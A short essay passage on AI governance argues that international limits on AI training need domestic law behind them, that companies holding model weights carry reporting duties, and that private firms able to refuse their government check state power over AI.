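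A promise to another country needs the same kind of law behind it. If the President agreed to limit training and no statute bound the companies, China would be right to doubt the promise. Companies can't sign treaties, but they have duties of their own, because they hold the weights, usually learn of a dangerous ability before any official does, and decide whether to report it.

The government could take over the leading companies, which would make custody and treaties simpler. But this would also give the capability directly to the people most able to overpower a rival, and foreign governments would notice. A private company that can refuse its own government is a modest check on that power. A government that punishes such refusals, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons, gives its rivals less reason to trust its restraint.
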